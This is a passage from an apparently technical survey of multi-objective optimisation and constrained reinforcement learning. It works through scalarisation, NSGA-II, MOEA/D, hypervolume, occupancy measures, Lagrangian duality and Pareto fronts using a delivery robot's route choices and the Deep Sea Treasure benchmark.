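Suppose the town opens a route F with a reward of 6 and a cost of 6. B dominates F because it has the same reward and a lower cost. But F's shortfalls are 4 and 4, so its Tchebycheff distance is 4, the same as B's. F also ties with B under a cost limit of 6, since both routes meet the limit and have a reward of 6. In either case, a program may return F.

Both methods ignore B's advantage over F on cost. The Tchebycheff distance depends only on the worst shortfall, and the limit requires only that the cost be low enough, which F's is. Neither method can return an option that another available option beats on every objective, because the better option would have a smaller distance, or would meet the limit with more reward. Their solutions are therefore weakly Pareto optimal, but need not be Pareto optimal. Zhang and Li (2007), in *MOEA/D*, write that every option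 with the smallest Tchebycheff distance is Pareto optimal, but F is a counterexample. Qiu and colleagues more carefully say that the method covers the weakly Pareto optimal policies.

The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls to each score. With a multiplier of 0.01 and equal weights, B scores $4 + 0.01 \times 7 = 4.07$ and F scores $4 + 0.01 \times 8 = 4.08$, which breaks the tie. With a cost limit, the engineer can do the same by subtracting 0.01 times the cost from the reward. The multiplier has to stay small. Under a limit of 5, for example, a multiplier above 2/3 would make C beat B, because the method would again become a weighted sum.

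#### Asking for what one wants

An owner may find it easier to name a target than to choose weights. In 1982 Andrzej Wierzbicki replaced the ideal point with a reference point, the set of values the decision maker hopes for. If the robot's owner hopes for a reward of 8 and a cost of 4, no route meets both targets, and B comes closest because it misses each by at most 2. If she hopes for a reward of 9 and a cost of 9, the method selects A, which beats both targets by 1. Miettinen and Hakanen stress that, with the small extra term, the method gives a Pareto optimal solution whether or not the target is attainable.

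They prefer using such methods interactively. In the NIMBUS method, which Miettinen helped to develop, a person looks at one solution and says which objectives should improve, which are fine and which may get worse, and by how much. Starting from A, the owner might ask for the lowest possible cost and allow the reward to fall to 5, which leads to B. She learns what is possible as she goes and doesn't have to judge dozens of solutions she would never want. But people may cling to the first solution they see, or refuse to give anything up. A later family of methods, NAUTILUS, therefore starts from the nadir point, from which every objective can improve.

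### Evolutionary search

A scalarisation finds one point per run. Evolutionary algorithms work on many points at once, so they can approximate a whole front in one run. They start with a population of random candidates, choose the better ones as parents, combine parts of two parents into a new candidate (crossover) and make small random changes (mutation). For the robot, a candidate might be a list of speeds for each street.

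With several objectives, it is hard to decide which candidates are better. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) presented NSGA-II, a method for doing this that became a standard tool. Its predecessor, NSGA, was slow, could lose good solutions it had already found, and required the user to set a parameter controlling how far apart solutions should be. Each generation of NSGA-II has four steps.

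1. **Combine parents and offspring.** If the population has $N$ members, they produce $N$ offspring, and all $2N$ compete for the next generation. A good parent can therefore survive for as long as nothing better appears.

2. **Sort by dominance.** For each candidate, the program counts how many others dominate it and lists those that it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero get rank 1. The program then takes one off the counts of everything they dominate, and the candidates whose counts fall to zero get rank 2, and so on. Among the five routes, A, B and C have counts of zero. D has a count of one because of B, and E has a count of one because of A, so both get rank 2.

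3. **Fill the next generation.** Whole ranks go in, best first, until one no longer fits. From that rank the program takes the candidates with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how isolated each one is. To compute it, the program looks at the candidate's two neighbours on each objective, divides the gap between them by the range of that objective and adds up the results. The candidates at the two ends count as infinitely isolated, so they come first.

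4. **Breed.** The program draws candidates in pairs. The one with the better rank becomes a parent, or, if their ranks are equal, the one with more space around it. Crossover and mutation then produce the next $N$ offspring.

*Multiobjective Optimization* works through a generation in which six of twelve designs survive and both objectives should be low. Ranks 1 and 2 contain five designs, so there is one place left for the four designs of rank 3, which have the values (4, 10), (5, 8), (9, 5) and (10, 4). Both objectives range over 6 units within this group. The design at (5, 8) has neighbours at 4 and 9 on one objective and at 5 and 10 on the other, so its crowding distance is

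$$\frac{9-4}{6} + \frac{10-5}{6} \approx 1.67.$$

The design at (9, 5) has a distance of 1.5. The two end designs rank above both of them, and the place goes to (10, 4).

B gets rank 1 alongside A and C because nothing dominates it, whether or not the front has a dent. NSGA-II's sorting also needs fewer comparisons than NSGA's in the worst case. With $M$ objectives and $N$ candidates, the number grows as $MN^2$ instead of $MN^3$. For two objectives and 100 candidates, that is on the order of twenty thousand comparisons instead of two million. Deb and colleagues found that, on most of their test problems, NSGA-II spread its solutions more widely and came closer to the true front than two other algorithms, PAES and SPEA.

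They also changed the definition of dominance to handle limits. A candidate that meets the limits dominates any that doesn't, and if two candidates both break them, the one with the smaller violation dominates. Under a cost limit of 5, B and C rank first, followed by D (1 over the limit), A (3 over), and E. D ranks above A, although A is Pareto optimal without the limit and D is not.

NSGA-II's main weakness is that it guarantees little about its results. Miettinen and Hakanen point out that the final candidates may be non-dominated only within the last population, and that untried options might dominate them all. Sorting by dominance also becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. If two candidates have random, independent values on $k$ objectives, the chance that either dominates the other is $2^{1-k}$. This is 1 in 2 for two objectives but 1 in 512 for ten, so nearly the whole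 population gets rank 1. A successor, NSGA-III (2014), replaced crowding distance with a set of reference points to handle four or more objectives.

#### Many scalarisations at once

Zhang and Li brought scalarisation back into evolutionary search. Their algorithm, MOEA/D, starts with evenly spread sets of weights. Each set defines a single-objective problem, usually using the Tchebycheff distance, and the program keeps one candidate solution for each problem. Problems with similar weights are neighbours and should have similar solutions, so the program makes each new candidate by combining two from the same neighbourhood. The new candidate replaces the current one for any neighbouring problem it solves better. Because nobody knows the ideal point in advance, the program uses the best value found so far for each objective.

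Suppose the program keeps three candidate routes for the robot, with weights on cost of 1/2, 1 and 3 times the weight on reward. The middle candidate is currently D, at a distance of 5. If crossover produces B, at a distance of 4, B replaces D. Once the search has found the best routes, the three candidates are A, B and C. If the program used weighted sums instead, B would not be among them.

If the neighbourhood is too small, parents resemble each other so closely that the search explores nothing new, and if it is too large, a parent may come from a very different problem and be of little use. In Zhang and Li's own tests, MOEA/D with the Tchebycheff distance performed about as well as NSGA-II on a set of continuous problems. On problems with three objectives it did much better, but only with a more elaborate scalarisation, which measures progress along a line from the ideal point and penalises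 distance from that line. The user has to set the size of the penalty.

Neither algorithm needs slopes, so both suit rough or discontinuous objectives. *Multiobjective Optimization* notes that solving a series of scalarised problems may be faster than one evolutionary run when slopes are available and a design has many variables.

### Measuring a front with hypervolume

Comparing two methods means comparing two sets of points, and often neither set is better throughout. In the late 1990s Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced the measure now known as hypervolume, which is the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a fixed reference point. With two objectives it is an area. For a set $S$ of routes with rewards $R(x)$ and costs $C(x)$, and a reference point with reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$,

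$$HV(S) = \text{area}\left(\bigcup_{x \in S} [r_0, R(x)] \times [C(x), c_0]\right).$$

For the robot, take a reference point with a reward of 0 and a cost of 10. The area under the front A, B, C is a staircase with three steps. Between costs of 2 and 5 the best reward is C's 4, between 5 and 8 it is B's 6, and between 8 and 10 it is A's 10:

$$3 \times 4 + 3 \times 6 + 2 \times 10 = 50.$$

Without B, C's step continues to a cost of 8 and the area is $6 \times 4 + 2 \times 10 = 44$, so a weighted sum that finds only A and C loses 6 of the 50 units. D and E add no area because the region they dominate lies inside the regions that B and A dominate.

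Hypervolume is a popular score because a single number reflects both how close a set of points is to the true front and how well it covers that front. If every point in one set is equal to or dominated by some point in another, the first set can't have the larger hypervolume. Adding a point that no member of the set dominates or equals always increases the hypervolume, provided the point is better than the reference point on every objective.

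However, the choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. Suppose one method finds A and B and another finds B and C. With the reference cost at 10, A and B cover 38 units and B and C cover 42. With the reference cost at 12, A and B cover 58 and B and C cover 54. The increase adds a strip 2 units wide to each set's area, and the strip is as tall as the set's highest reward, which is 10 for A and B but only 6 for B and C. A higher reference cost therefore favours the set that contains the riskier route.

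The scale of an objective can have the same effect. Changing units, say from euros to cents, multiplies every area by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as the reference point is converted too. A nonlinear change of scale can change the ranking. Suppose each route's cost is the speed of a typical collision, and another engineer records its energy instead, which grows with the square of the speed. The costs of A, B and C become 64, 25 and 4, and the reference cost becomes 100. A and B now cover 594 units and B and C cover 534, so the ranking reverses, although the dominance relations between routes stay the same.

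An owner who cares about safety has another reason to check the reference point. If A's reward rose from 10 to 14, the hypervolume would grow by 8, more than B contributes in total, even if the owner would never accept A's cost of 8. She could exclude A by lowering the reference cost to her limit of 5. But B's cost is exactly 5, so B would also cover no area and add nothing to the score, even though it is the best route she is willing to use.

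## Safety as a limit on cost, 1983 to 2019

Under a cost limit of 5, the delivery robot's best single route is B. If the robot may pick its route at random each morning, it can earn more reward on average for the same average cost. The theory behind this comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning.

The standard model for treating safety as a limit on cost is the constrained MDP, an MDP with a limit $d$ on expected cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. An early paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for problems with limits on long-run averages. Kallenberg (1983) treated total rewards in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*. Altman (1999) extended the theory to infinitely many states and actions in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

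Kallenberg noted that the usual algorithms for MDPs can't handle such limits. They choose the best action in each state separately, but a limit makes these choices depend on each other. If a robot risks a collision at one corner, it can take less risk at the next.

A limit can also make the best policy depend on where the robot starts. Suppose it starts from a north depot on half its days and a south depot on the rest, and can take the same five routes from either. Taking A from the north and C from the south keeps the average cost within a limit of 5. If the robot started from the north every day, the same policy would have a cost of 8. Kallenberg therefore defines the best policy for given probabilities of starting in each state.

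### Occupancy measures

The expected return is a nonlinear function of a policy's probabilities. Suppose that a robot at a kerb can either wait or cross at each step, and that crossing brings a reward of 10 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, crossing immediately gives an expected return of 10, and never crossing gives 0. Tossing a fair coin at each step gives 9.09 rather than the midpoint of 5, because the robot usually crosses within a few steps.

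The occupancy measure avoids this problem. It records how often, in expectation, a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(s_k = s,\, a_k = a \mid \pi).$$

The return is then a plain sum of each pair's reward times its visits, and the cost is a sum of the same kind:

$$J_R = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\rho(s,a), \qquad J_C = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\rho(s,a).$$

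| Policy at the kerb | Visits to "wait" | Visits to "cross" | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0.91 | 0.91 | 9.09 |
| Never cross | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Not every list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because the robot must arrive in a state as often as it acts there. The visits to a state must equal the probability of starting in it plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. This gives one equation for each state $s'$, and the whole constrained MDP becomes

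$$\max_{\rho \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\rho(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\rho(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a \rho(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

For the coin-tossing robot, the equation at the kerb reads 1.82 = 1 + 0.9 × 0.91.

This is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Researchers had known since 1960 how to write ordinary MDPs in this form. Kallenberg pointed out that the form also accepts extra limits, and that many industrial firms already had software for solving it. To recover a policy from a solution, the engineer divides the visits to each action by the visits to its state:

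$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}.$$

Kallenberg proved that, if every state has some chance of being the starting state, this matches the solutions one to one with the policies that use only the current state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines the problem over all policies, including those that use the full history. But Kallenberg showed that for any such policy, a policy without memory has the same expected visits, so remembering the past brings no advantage here.

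The average of any two policies' occupancy measures satisfies the same linear equations, so it is also the occupancy measure of some policy. At the kerb, the average of "always cross" and "never cross" is 5 visits to "wait" and 0.5 to "cross". The matching policy waits with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, at each step, and its return is 5. Because return and cost are both linear in the visits, this policy's return and cost lie halfway between those of the original two. Weighted averages with unequal weights give every other point on the line between them. The achievable pairs of return and cost therefore form a convex set.

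The argument holds only if policies can choose actions at random. Kallenberg showed that deterministic policies correspond to the corners of the set of solutions and gave an example in which no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem.

### A mixture that beats route B

The robot makes its only choice at the depot, so its occupancy measure is just a list of five probabilities, $p_A$ to $p_E$. With a limit of 5, the linear programme is

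$$\max \; 10p_A + 6p_B + 4p_C + 5p_D + 10p_E$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad 8p_A + 5p_B + 2p_C + 6p_D + 9p_E \le 5.$$

The solution is to take A or C with equal probability, which gives an expected reward of (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and an expected cost of (8 + 2)/2 = 5. No route's reward exceeds its cost by more than 2, so no mixture with an expected cost of 5 or less can have an expected reward above 7.

The mixture dominates B, which has the same cost but a reward of only 6. With random choices allowed, the front is the straight line from C to A, on which reward equals cost plus 2, and B is no longer Pareto optimal. The front no longer has the dent that kept weighted sums from selecting B. An example by Qiu and colleagues works the same way. One of its four actions has rewards of 0.65 and 0.3 on two objectives, and no weighted sum selects it, although no other single action dominates it. But a robot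 that takes an action worth (1, 0) on 30% of runs and one worth (0.5, 0.5) on the rest averages 0.65 and 0.35, which is equal on the first objective and better on the second.

The best policy seldom needs much randomness. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which randomisation adds no more actions than there are limits. The robot has one limit and adds one alternative to its usual route.

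*Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* considers the average reward per step over an endless run and finds that the optimal policy may need to change over time as well as randomise.

### Expected cost, single runs and rare disasters

The mixture meets the limit only on average. If each route always costs the amount in the table, half the runs cost 8 and half cost 2. Someone who lives beside route A doesn't benefit from the quiet days on route C.

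Reapplying the limit after the draw can also change the decision. Once the robot has drawn A, its expected cost for the day is 8, so the owner would forbid the trip. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that under a limit on expected visits, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan should itself be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Limits that apply to each run don't have this problem.

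The owner could therefore choose a different kind of limit. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes limits on the expected cost, on the chance of exceeding a budget, and on the cost of every run. Another kind, from finance, limits the average cost of the worst runs, usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The table shows the best policy under each limit, where $C$ is the cost of a run.

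| Limit | Formula | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs cost at most 5 on average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 5$ | A or C with equal chance | 7 |
| At most one run in ten costs more than 5 | $\Pr(C > 5) \le 0.1$ | B, but A one time in ten | 6.4 |
| The worst tenth of runs cost at most 5 on average | $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) \le 5$ | B | 6 |
| Every run costs at most 5 | $\Pr(C \le 5) = 1$ | B | 6 |

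Allowing one bad run in ten is stricter than limiting the average cost in some cases and looser in others. It rules out the equal mixture of A and C but allows a policy with an average cost of 5.3. It also doesn't limit how bad the bad runs are, so the robot could take E instead of A on those runs.

These differences become large for a rare disaster. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of causing an accident with a cost of 50,000, and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected cost is 5, the same as B's, and far fewer than one in ten of its runs are bad. But the worst tenth of its runs cost 50 on average, so it fails the tail limit, and it also fails the limit on every run.

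A limit on every run is the natural choice if some policy can rule the disaster out. On a public street probably none can, in which case no policy would qualify. If all the possible disasters are about equally bad, the owner can limit their probability directly, for example to one in a million. If they vary in severity, a tail limit is better because it takes severity into account, but the tail has to be narrow, since the robot's average cost over the worst half of the runs is only 10. An expected cost limit is better suited to frequent, minor harms that add up, such as scrapes and wear.

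Rare events are still hard to measure under any of these limits. For example, the robot above has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without an accident.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of limit, including some that apply at every step, such as a speed limit that changes along a road. They also explain how an expected cost can control the probability of harm. If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, then

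$$\Pr(\text{ever unsafe}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}],$$

because a run that becomes unsafe has at least one unsafe step. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.001 therefore keeps the probability at or below 0.001. The method can be too cautious. If one run in a thousand leaves the robot stuck in a road for 50 steps, the probability is 0.001 but the expected number is 0.05, so the limit rejects a robot that meets the actual requirement. Discounting causes the opposite error. With a discount factor of 0.9, an accident on the fifty-first step counts for only half a percent of one on the first, and the guarantee no longer holds.

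Expected cost limits remain popular partly because they are easy to compute with. For stochastic policies, linear programming solves them in polynomial time. McMahan reports that the other kinds of limit are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case exactly unless P = NP. Requiring a deterministic policy makes even a single expected limit NP-hard. One reason for the difficulty is that the agent may need to remember its cost so far. For example, if the limit is 5 for every run, a robot that has already incurred a cost of 4 has to be more careful than one that has incurred none. McMahan gives a fast approximate method for all these cases when the number of limits is fixed. It finds a policy with at least as much return as the best permitted one, but which may exceed the limit by a small amount that the user chooses in advance.

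### The multiplier as a price

Kuhn and Tucker attached prices to constraints, and the same idea turns a constrained MDP into an ordinary one. Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be a price per unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, and define the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The agent pays $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the limit and earns $\lambda$ for each unit below it. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy can reach at that price, and let $R^*(d)$ be the highest return within the limit. A policy that meets the limit pays nothing and may earn a bonus, so its $L$ is at least its return. Therefore

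$$g(\lambda) \ge R^*(d) \quad \text{for every } \lambda \ge 0.$$

Each value of the multiplier $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the return, and the best value gives the lowest bound. For the robot with $d = 5$, route A scores $10 - 3\lambda$, B scores 6 and C scores $4 + 3\lambda$. Routes D and E always score below the best of these three, except that E ties with A at $\lambda = 0$. The bound is the highest score, which is 10 at $\lambda = 0$, 8.5 at 0.5, 7 at 1 and 10 at 2. The best multiplier is 1, and its bound of 7 equals the reward of the mixture.

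This price of 1 is also the slope of the front. To see why, suppose that the best multiplier $\lambda^*$ gives a bound exactly equal to $R^*(d)$. Changing the limit to $d'$ adds $\lambda^*(d' - d)$ to every policy's score, so the bound for the new limit is

$$R^*(d') \le R^*(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope $\lambda^*$. It touches the front at $d$ and never passes below it, so if the front has a single slope at $d$, that slope is $\lambda^*$. Raising the robot's limit from 5 to 6 raises its best reward from 7 to 8. Above a limit of 8, the front is flat because A already has the highest reward, so the best multiplier is 0. At 8 the front has a corner, and any multiplier from 0 to 1 is optimal.

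In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) interpret the slope as the return an agent gains for each extra unit of allowed cost. Where the slope is steep, tightening the limit greatly reduces the return. They measured how the slope varies between and within simulated tasks.

### Zero duality gap

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward within the limit. If the robot must choose one route and stick to it, the lowest bound is 7 but the best reward within the limit is B's 6, so the gap is 1. This is how far B lies below the line between A and C. With random mixtures of routes, the best reward is also 7, so the gap is zero.

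Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that the gap is zero under suitable conditions when the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved it for continuous states and actions, such as a robot's position and steering angle. Their theorem explicitly assumes that every reward and cost per step is bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). It also relies on discounting and on a free choice among all stochastic policies. For the robot, Slater's condition holds with a limit of 5 because C has a cost of only 2. It fails with a limit of 2 because C then has no room to spare.

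The result is surprising because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, a constrained MDP is not concave in the policy, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap. Paternain and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using occupancy measures. They treat the best return as a function of the limits, then take the best policy for each of two settings of the limits. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures gives a policy that meets the averaged limits and has the average of the two returns. The best return under the averaged limits is therefore at least that high, so the function is concave. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, concavity and Slater's condition together imply that the gap is zero.

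They conclude that weights and limits trace the same Pareto front. An engineer can set a limit and search for the matching weight, or set a weight and accept the resulting cost. But the right weight does not always identify the right policy. With a limit of 5 and a weight of 1, routes A and C and every mixture of them tie with a score of 7. An algorithm that maximises this score may return A, which breaks the limit, or C, which gives up 3 units of reward.

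Neural networks add another difficulty, because they can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues suppose that, in every state, the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$. The lowest bound that an engineer finds with the network then falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\bigl(B_0 + \lambda B\bigr)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

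Here $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest reward and cost per step, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. If $B_0$, $B$ and $\lambda$ are all 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 2, out of a possible return of 100. They admit that most networks in use don't meet the assumption, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action. Such a network can't represent passing an obstacle on the left or the right with equal chance, and may steer towards the middle.

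They tested the theory in a small grid world where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter path uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When the program found the exact best policy for each weight on safety, the gap effectively vanished. When it took only one approximate training step for each weight, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. The gap widened when neighbouring squares were merged into blocks in which the agent had to act the same way, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

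The result also depends on knowing how the world responds to actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers an agent that knows each transition probability only within a range and must guard against the worst case. It gives an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when each range shrinks to a single value. The averaging argument fails because a policy has a different occupancy measure for each possible set of transition probabilities.

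### When a constrained optimum is Pareto optimal

A constrained problem may have several solutions. If some policy meets the limit and the set of reachable values is closed and bounded, at least one solution is Pareto optimal when return and cost are both objectives. One such solution is a policy with the lowest cost among those that reach the highest return within the limit. Any policy that dominated it would have no more cost, so it would also meet the limit, and its return could not be higher. It would therefore need the same return and a strictly lower cost, which is impossible because the chosen policy already has the lowest cost at that return.

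The other solutions need not be Pareto optimal. With a limit of 9, for example, E ties with A. The best multiplier at this limit is zero, so the Lagrangian does not penalise E's extra damage. But when the gap is zero and a best multiplier $\lambda^*$ is positive, every solution maximises $J_R - \lambda^* J_C$, a weighted sum with positive weights, and so is Pareto optimal.

The small cost penalty that breaks ties in the epsilon-constraint method also rules out E. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) uses a related construction for several objectives, defining the reward of a constrained MDP so that only Pareto optimal policies can solve it. Another option is to choose the limits carefully. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a condition on the limits that guarantees a Pareto optimal solution, but describes it as too conservative in practice. The condition may exclude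 many Pareto optimal points, and checking it requires sorting all the policies again at every step.

### Cutting a front at the limit

An owner who already has the whole Pareto front may hope to apply a safety limit afterwards by deleting every point whose cost exceeds it. This should leave the safe Pareto front, which is the Pareto front among only the policies that meet the limit.

If cost is one of the objectives, removing the unsafe policies from the Pareto front leaves exactly the policies that are Pareto optimal among the safe ones. A policy that dominates a safe one has no more cost, so it is safe too. Removing unsafe policies therefore doesn't change which safe policies are dominated. With a limit of 5 and no mixtures, cutting A from the front leaves B and C, the Pareto optimal safe routes. With mixtures, the cut leaves the part of the line from C to the equal mixture of A and C.

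If the rewards are the only objectives and the cost is just a limit, a policy can be Pareto optimal among safe policies even though an unsafe policy dominates it, as Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the owner scores each route on speed and energy saving.

| Route | Speed | Energy saving | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 8 |
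| B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 6 | 9 |

On the two rewards alone, A dominates every other route, so the full front contains only A. Removing policies that cost more than 5 leaves that front empty, even though B and C are both safe. Neither dominates the other, so both belong on the safe front. The method also fails when mixtures are allowed. The equal mixture of A and C has a speed of 7, an energy saving of 6.5 and a cost of 5. It dominates every other safe policy, but A dominates it. An engineer who plots only the rewards therefore has to search again among the safe policies whenever the owner sets or changes the limit. Keeping cost as a third axis avoids the repeated search but makes the front larger.

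## Agents with several rewards, 1998 to 2026

Constrained MDP theory assumes knowledge of how the world responds to each action. A reinforcement learning agent starts without this knowledge and learns a policy by trial and error. If such an agent has several rewards and its policies must be deterministic, the achievable values form an irregular shape, with dents that weighted sums can't reach. The dents disappear if policies may choose at random, though researchers believed otherwise for many years. Even with random choices, weighted sums tend to miss most of the front in practice.

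### One policy or many

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, by Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári (1998), compared policies by a fixed total ordering, which ranks every pair of outcomes. One such ordering ranks policies by reward and uses cost only to break ties. Under this ordering, the delivery robot's single best route is A, which ties with E on reward but has a lower cost. An agent with a total ordering needs to learn only one policy, but somebody has to choose the ordering before training starts.

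In their survey, Roijers and colleagues describe when an agent needs more than one policy. One policy is enough if an engineer knows the weights in advance, because she can add up the weighted rewards and train an ordinary agent. If the weights become known only after training, perhaps because they depend on market prices, the agent needs a policy ready for each possibility. It also needs a set of policies if a person will choose one after looking at the results, without stating any weights.

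The size of this set depends on the person's preferences. If those preferences can be expressed as a weighted sum of the rewards, the agent can discard every policy that no weighted sum selects. In *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, Röpke (2026) calls what remains the convex coverage set, defined as the points that no weighted average of other points dominates. If the robot must stick to one route, this set contains A and C. An owner whose preferences don't fit a weighted sum may want B, and so needs the whole Pareto front. Röpke cites research on travel, health care and farming in which people had such preferences.

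### Deep Sea Treasure

Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2008) argued against weighted sums in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts*. Their test problem, Deep Sea Treasure, became standard. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time until it reaches one of ten treasures on the sea bed. It has two objectives, a large treasure and a short trip, and the larger treasures are further away.

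| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |

All ten trips are Pareto optimal. Suppose the engineer subtracts a fixed penalty from the treasure for each step. The submarine goes for the treasure of 124 if the penalty is below about 6.8, and for the treasure of 1 if it is above. At the penalty where these two trips tie, both score −5.8 and none of the other eight scores more than −18.5. Maximizing this weighted sum therefore finds only two of the ten trips.

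As with the robot's routes, choosing between policies at random changes the front. A submarine that goes for the largest treasure on four runs in nine, and for the nearest on the rest, averages 9 steps and 55.7 in treasure per run. The direct 9-step trip collects 16. Similar mixtures dominate all eight trips that the weighted sum misses. In a 2009 paper, Vamplew and colleagues recommended such mixtures, in which the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start of each run and keeps to it.

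### The shape of the achievable values

Most modern agents instead follow a stationary policy, which draws a new action at random at every step, based only on the current state. Averaging two policies' action probabilities need not give the average of their returns, as in the example of the robot at the kerb. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) nevertheless proved, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, that the set of stationary policies' values is convex. According to their paper, researchers had assumed for more than a decade that this mismatch made the set irregular in shape.

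The running example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. Whichever action the agent takes, it has a 50% chance of staying in its current state. Each action gives a pair of rewards, and the discount factor is 0.5.

| State | Rewards for $a_0$ | Rewards for $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| $s_1$ | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

An agent that starts in $s_0$ makes 1.5 discounted visits to $s_0$ and 0.5 to $s_1$. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the average reward pairs that it collects per visit, its expected returns are

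$$V(s_0) = 1.5\,r_0 + 0.5\,r_1.$$

This gives the following values for the four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Action in $s_0$ | Action in $s_1$ | First return | Second return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | 4 | 8.5 |
| X | $a_0$ | $a_0$ | 6.5 | 8 |
| Y | $a_1$ | $a_1$ | 10 | 2.5 |
| Z | $a_1$ | $a_0$ | 12.5 | 2 |

None of the four points dominates another. If the agent can choose actions at random, the achievable values fill the parallelogram with these points as its corners, and the Pareto front consists of the line segments from W to X and from X to Z. Y lies below the front, since an agent that always takes $a_0$ in $s_1$ and takes it a quarter of the time in $s_0$ gets (11, 3.5), which dominates Y.

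#### How the proof works

Lu and colleagues first consider changing the policy in a single state. This moves the values along a straight line, whichever state the agent starts from. For example, raising the probability of $a_0$ in $s_0$ from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the values of starting in $s_0$ by (−1.2, +1.2) and those of starting in $s_1$ by (−0.4, +0.4). The change for $s_1$ is a third as large because the agent has to reach $s_0$ first, and discounting shrinks the effect.

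The next step is to combine small changes to the policy in several states. If these could only move the values to one side of a line through their current position, the current policy would already maximise some weighted sum of the values, possibly with negative weights. So if a policy maximises no weighted sum, small changes to it can move the values in any direction.

Consider the straight line between the values of two stationary policies that don't maximise any weighted sum of the rewards. No point on the line maximises a weighted sum either, because one of the two ends would then have to maximise it too. The agent can therefore move along the line from one end to the other by gradually adjusting its policy, so every point on the line is the value of some stationary policy. Policies that do maximise a weighted sum have values on the boundary of the set of all such values, and including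 them keeps the set convex.

The paper's second proof uses the convexity of occupancy measures, so the mathematics needed to refute the old belief had been in print since Kallenberg's 1983 work.

#### Improving several states at once

With one reward, a learning algorithm can reach the best policy by improving one state at a time, but with several rewards it can get stuck at a dominated policy. In the example, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its action in both states gets (8.25, 5.25) from $s_0$. Any change to its policy in just one of the states raises one return and lowers the other. But if it always takes $a_0$ in $s_1$ and takes it 62.5% of the time in $s_0$, it gets (8.75, 5.75), which is better on both.

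Lu and colleagues classify the coin-tossing policy as Pareto optimal when every starting state's returns count as separate objectives, because no small change improves both returns from both starting states, but it is not Pareto optimal when the agent starts in $s_0$. They proved that, if the agent can keep reaching every state, the same policies are Pareto optimal whichever state it starts in, and also when the values are averaged over starting states. As the discount factor approaches 1, the stricter and looser definitions converge.

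#### Weights for every point

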